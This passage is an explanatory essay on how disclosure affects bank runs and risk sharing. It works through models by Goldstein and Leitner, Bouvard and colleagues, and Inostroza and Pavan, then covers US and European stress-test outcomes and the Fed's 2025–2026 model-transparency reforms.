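Better-informed people trade more aggressively on what they know, so doubling β quadruples the precision of the price, α. Let s = 1. When β = 1, α is also 1 and there is one equilibrium. Once β passes about 1.85, α is above 3.4 and self-fulfilling attacks become possible. Better private information therefore brings back the uncertainty it removed when the public signal was fixed.

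This result depends on how much noise the market adds. If the asset's payout is only loosely tied to θ, the price can never become very precise, and a single equilibrium returns when private signals are good enough. The result can also arise without a financial market. Depositors who see news reports of queues outside a bank get a public signal of what others are doing, and that signal improves as the people in the queue become better informed.

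Angeletos and Werning note that adding an official announcement to the information in the price would only make multiple equilibria more likely. This is a fair warning for a central bank under attack. It is harder to apply if the announcement also makes the price less informative, as in Morris and Shin's 2005 model, because the announcement then partly replaces the price as a public signal.

### Why early news can destroy insurance

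Bank regulators face this problem with stress tests, which estimate how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Publishing the results can stop a run on a sound bank or start one on a weak bank, and it can also do harm unrelated to runs.

Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971 how disclosure can prevent people from sharing risk. Suppose two merchants each own a ship worth 100, and one ship, equally likely to be either, will sink. If they agree in advance to share whatever arrives, each gets 50 for certain. If someone announces which ship will sink before they sign, the owner of the safe ship won't agree. Expecting this announcement, each merchant faces an even chance of 100 or nothing. For a merchant whose satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, that gamble is worth only as much as 25 for certain. Both merchants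 would therefore pay to prevent the announcement, even though it is free and accurate.

Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, apply this idea to banks, which share risks by trading with each other and with investors. They find that disclosure can destroy opportunities to share risks, but that some disclosure may be necessary for any risk sharing to occur.

A small example shows both effects. Ten banks each need 100 in cash next month and will fail without it. Their loans will be repaid too late, so the banks must sell them. A good bank's loans are worth 120 and a bad bank's are worth 60. Only the regulator knows which banks are good, but investors know how many are. When investors can't tell a group of banks apart, they pay each bank the average value of the group's loans.

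In normal times, seven of the ten banks are good. If the regulator says nothing, investors pay 102 for any bank's loans and all ten banks survive. In bad times, only five are good and the loans are worth 90 on average, so all ten fail if the regulator says nothing. The regulator can instead pass the five good banks and two of the bad ones. Loans from these seven are worth just under 103 on average, so all seven survive.

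| What the regulator publishes | Survivors in normal times | Survivors in bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Every bank's result | 7 | 5 |
| Grouped results | 10 | 7 |

In normal times the best grouping puts all ten banks together, which is the same as disclosing nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein and Leitner likewise concluded that, in their model, no disclosure is best in normal times and partial disclosure is best in bad times.

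Investors know the rule and pay a fair price for the group, so the pass does not deceive them. But the rule works only while nobody can tell the banks in the group apart. If an analyst identified the two bad banks, they would fail. The problem is harder when banks know their own quality, because a very good bank may refuse to sell at the group's price. The best policy can then involve several cut-offs, or even put some stronger banks in a lower group than weaker ones.

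### A regulator that speaks only in a crisis

*Transparency in the Financial System* (2015), by Matthieu Bouvard, Pierre Chaigneau and Adolfo de Motta, studies banks whose short-term lenders may refuse to renew their loans. Here too, publishing results for individual banks helps in a crisis, when lenders would otherwise abandon every bank, but does harm in normal times, when lenders would otherwise support them all. A regulator should therefore publish these results only in a crisis.

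Publication then reveals to everyone that there is a crisis, so the regulator is tempted to stay quiet. In the example above, suppose bad times come one year in five and investors can't tell which kind of year it is. If they trusted silence to mean normal times, a regulator that stayed silent in bad times could save all ten banks at investors' expense. But if investors expected silence every year, they would pay only 99.6 for a bank's loans, and all ten banks would fail even in normal times. A rule that fixes in advance what the regulator will publish is therefore worth having, even if it sometimes makes the regulator publish results it would rather hide.

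Nicolas Inostroza and Alessandro Pavan return to the global game in *Adversarial Coordination and Public Information Design*. Their regulator assumes that depositors will run whenever a run is one of the possible equilibria, and designs the test for that worst case. Under the best test, depositors can tell from the result whether everyone will run or nobody will, though they may still disagree about how strong the bank is. Under some conditions, a pass or fail result is enough.

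The currency model illustrates this if θ is the smallest share of depositors whose withdrawals would bring down a bank. Let β = 100 and c = 1/2. If the regulator publishes θ exactly, a run could bring down any bank with θ below 1. If it publishes nothing, only banks with θ below 0.5 collapse. If it publishes a pass grade for every bank with θ above about 0.31 and a fail grade for the others, no run on a passing bank is possible in equilibrium, so only banks below about 0.31 collapse.

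A pass prevents a run by ruling out the possibility that the bank is among the weakest. A depositor who was only just willing to run now has less reason to, and stays. Depositors with slightly worse signals then have less to fear from other people's withdrawals, so they stay too. With a lower pass mark, this chain would stop partway and some passing banks could still face a run. The danger of a precise public signal is therefore a reason to publish coarse test results, and not necessarily a reason to publish nothing.

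### What happened after published tests

In May 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators published bank-by-bank results for 19 of the largest banking groups and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion or so in new capital. Most raised it from private investors, and confidence in the banks recovered. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied share prices around the announcement and found that investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but that the size of the shortfalls gave them new information.

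Europe's early stress tests went worse. Only seven of 91 banks failed the July 2010 test, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but the country needed an international rescue that November. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next test in July 2011 but needed a rescue that October. After that, investors had good reason to distrust a passing result.

The American results were more believable, but the US Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it elsewhere, so the effect of disclosure in 2009 can't be separated from that of the promised money. In the ten-bank example, a government willing to provide 40 to each bad bank could publish everything in bad times and lose none of them, at a cost of 200. With grouped results it would need only 120. Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests* reports evidence that the tests give markets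 useful information in downturns, while many critics consider them unreliable and open to gaming.

### The Fed opens its models to comment

The latest American changes concern how the Fed reaches its results. Banks had long complained that its models were opaque and produced erratic capital requirements. Their trade groups sued in December 2024, the same month the Fed said it would revise the test. In October 2025 the Fed issued two proposals (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). One invited public comment on the models and would require the Fed to do the same for major model changes and each year's scenarios. The other invited comment on the 2026 scenarios. The model documents would cover equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

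In February 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) settled the scenarios for that year's stress test but froze until 2027 the capital requirements that depend on it, so that it could first consider comments on the models. In the June results, the largest banks' capital fell less in the hypothetical recession than in any test since 2020, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). From 2028, requirements will depend on the average of a bank's last two tests. Bao Yilong (2026) reports on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the Fed expects its changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on their overall level.

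Publishing models is a different question from publishing results. A bank that knows the model can invest heavily in assets whose risks the model understates. But Leitner and Williams (2017), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, show that secrecy can also discourage worthwhile loans, because a bank may decide not to make one if it can't predict how the regulator will treat it. They find that if the regulator can also set the pass mark, secrecy is the wrong choice when the regulator is sufficiently uncertain about what the banks are like. That supports the reform only if the Fed is willing to raise the pass mark when banks learn to game the test. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

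The test may also contain an error that affects every bank. In the 2024 test, the banks' capital fell by a projected 2.8 percentage points, but two years later the projected fall was only 1.6 points. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) attributes much of the recent improvement to high long-term interest rates, which raise banks' projected income, while the test captures only part of the losses those rates cause on bonds and loans that banks already hold. The test's scenarios also assume that rates fall in a recession, so they leave out a recession with stubborn inflation. If the critique is right, the results make all the large banks look safer than they are, and depositors who rely on the results would discover the mistake at the same time.

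Averaging would then slow the correction. If a bank's projected loss rose from 3 percentage points in one test to 5 in the next, the Fed would base its requirement on the average, 4, while anyone who read the latest result would see 5 and could run.
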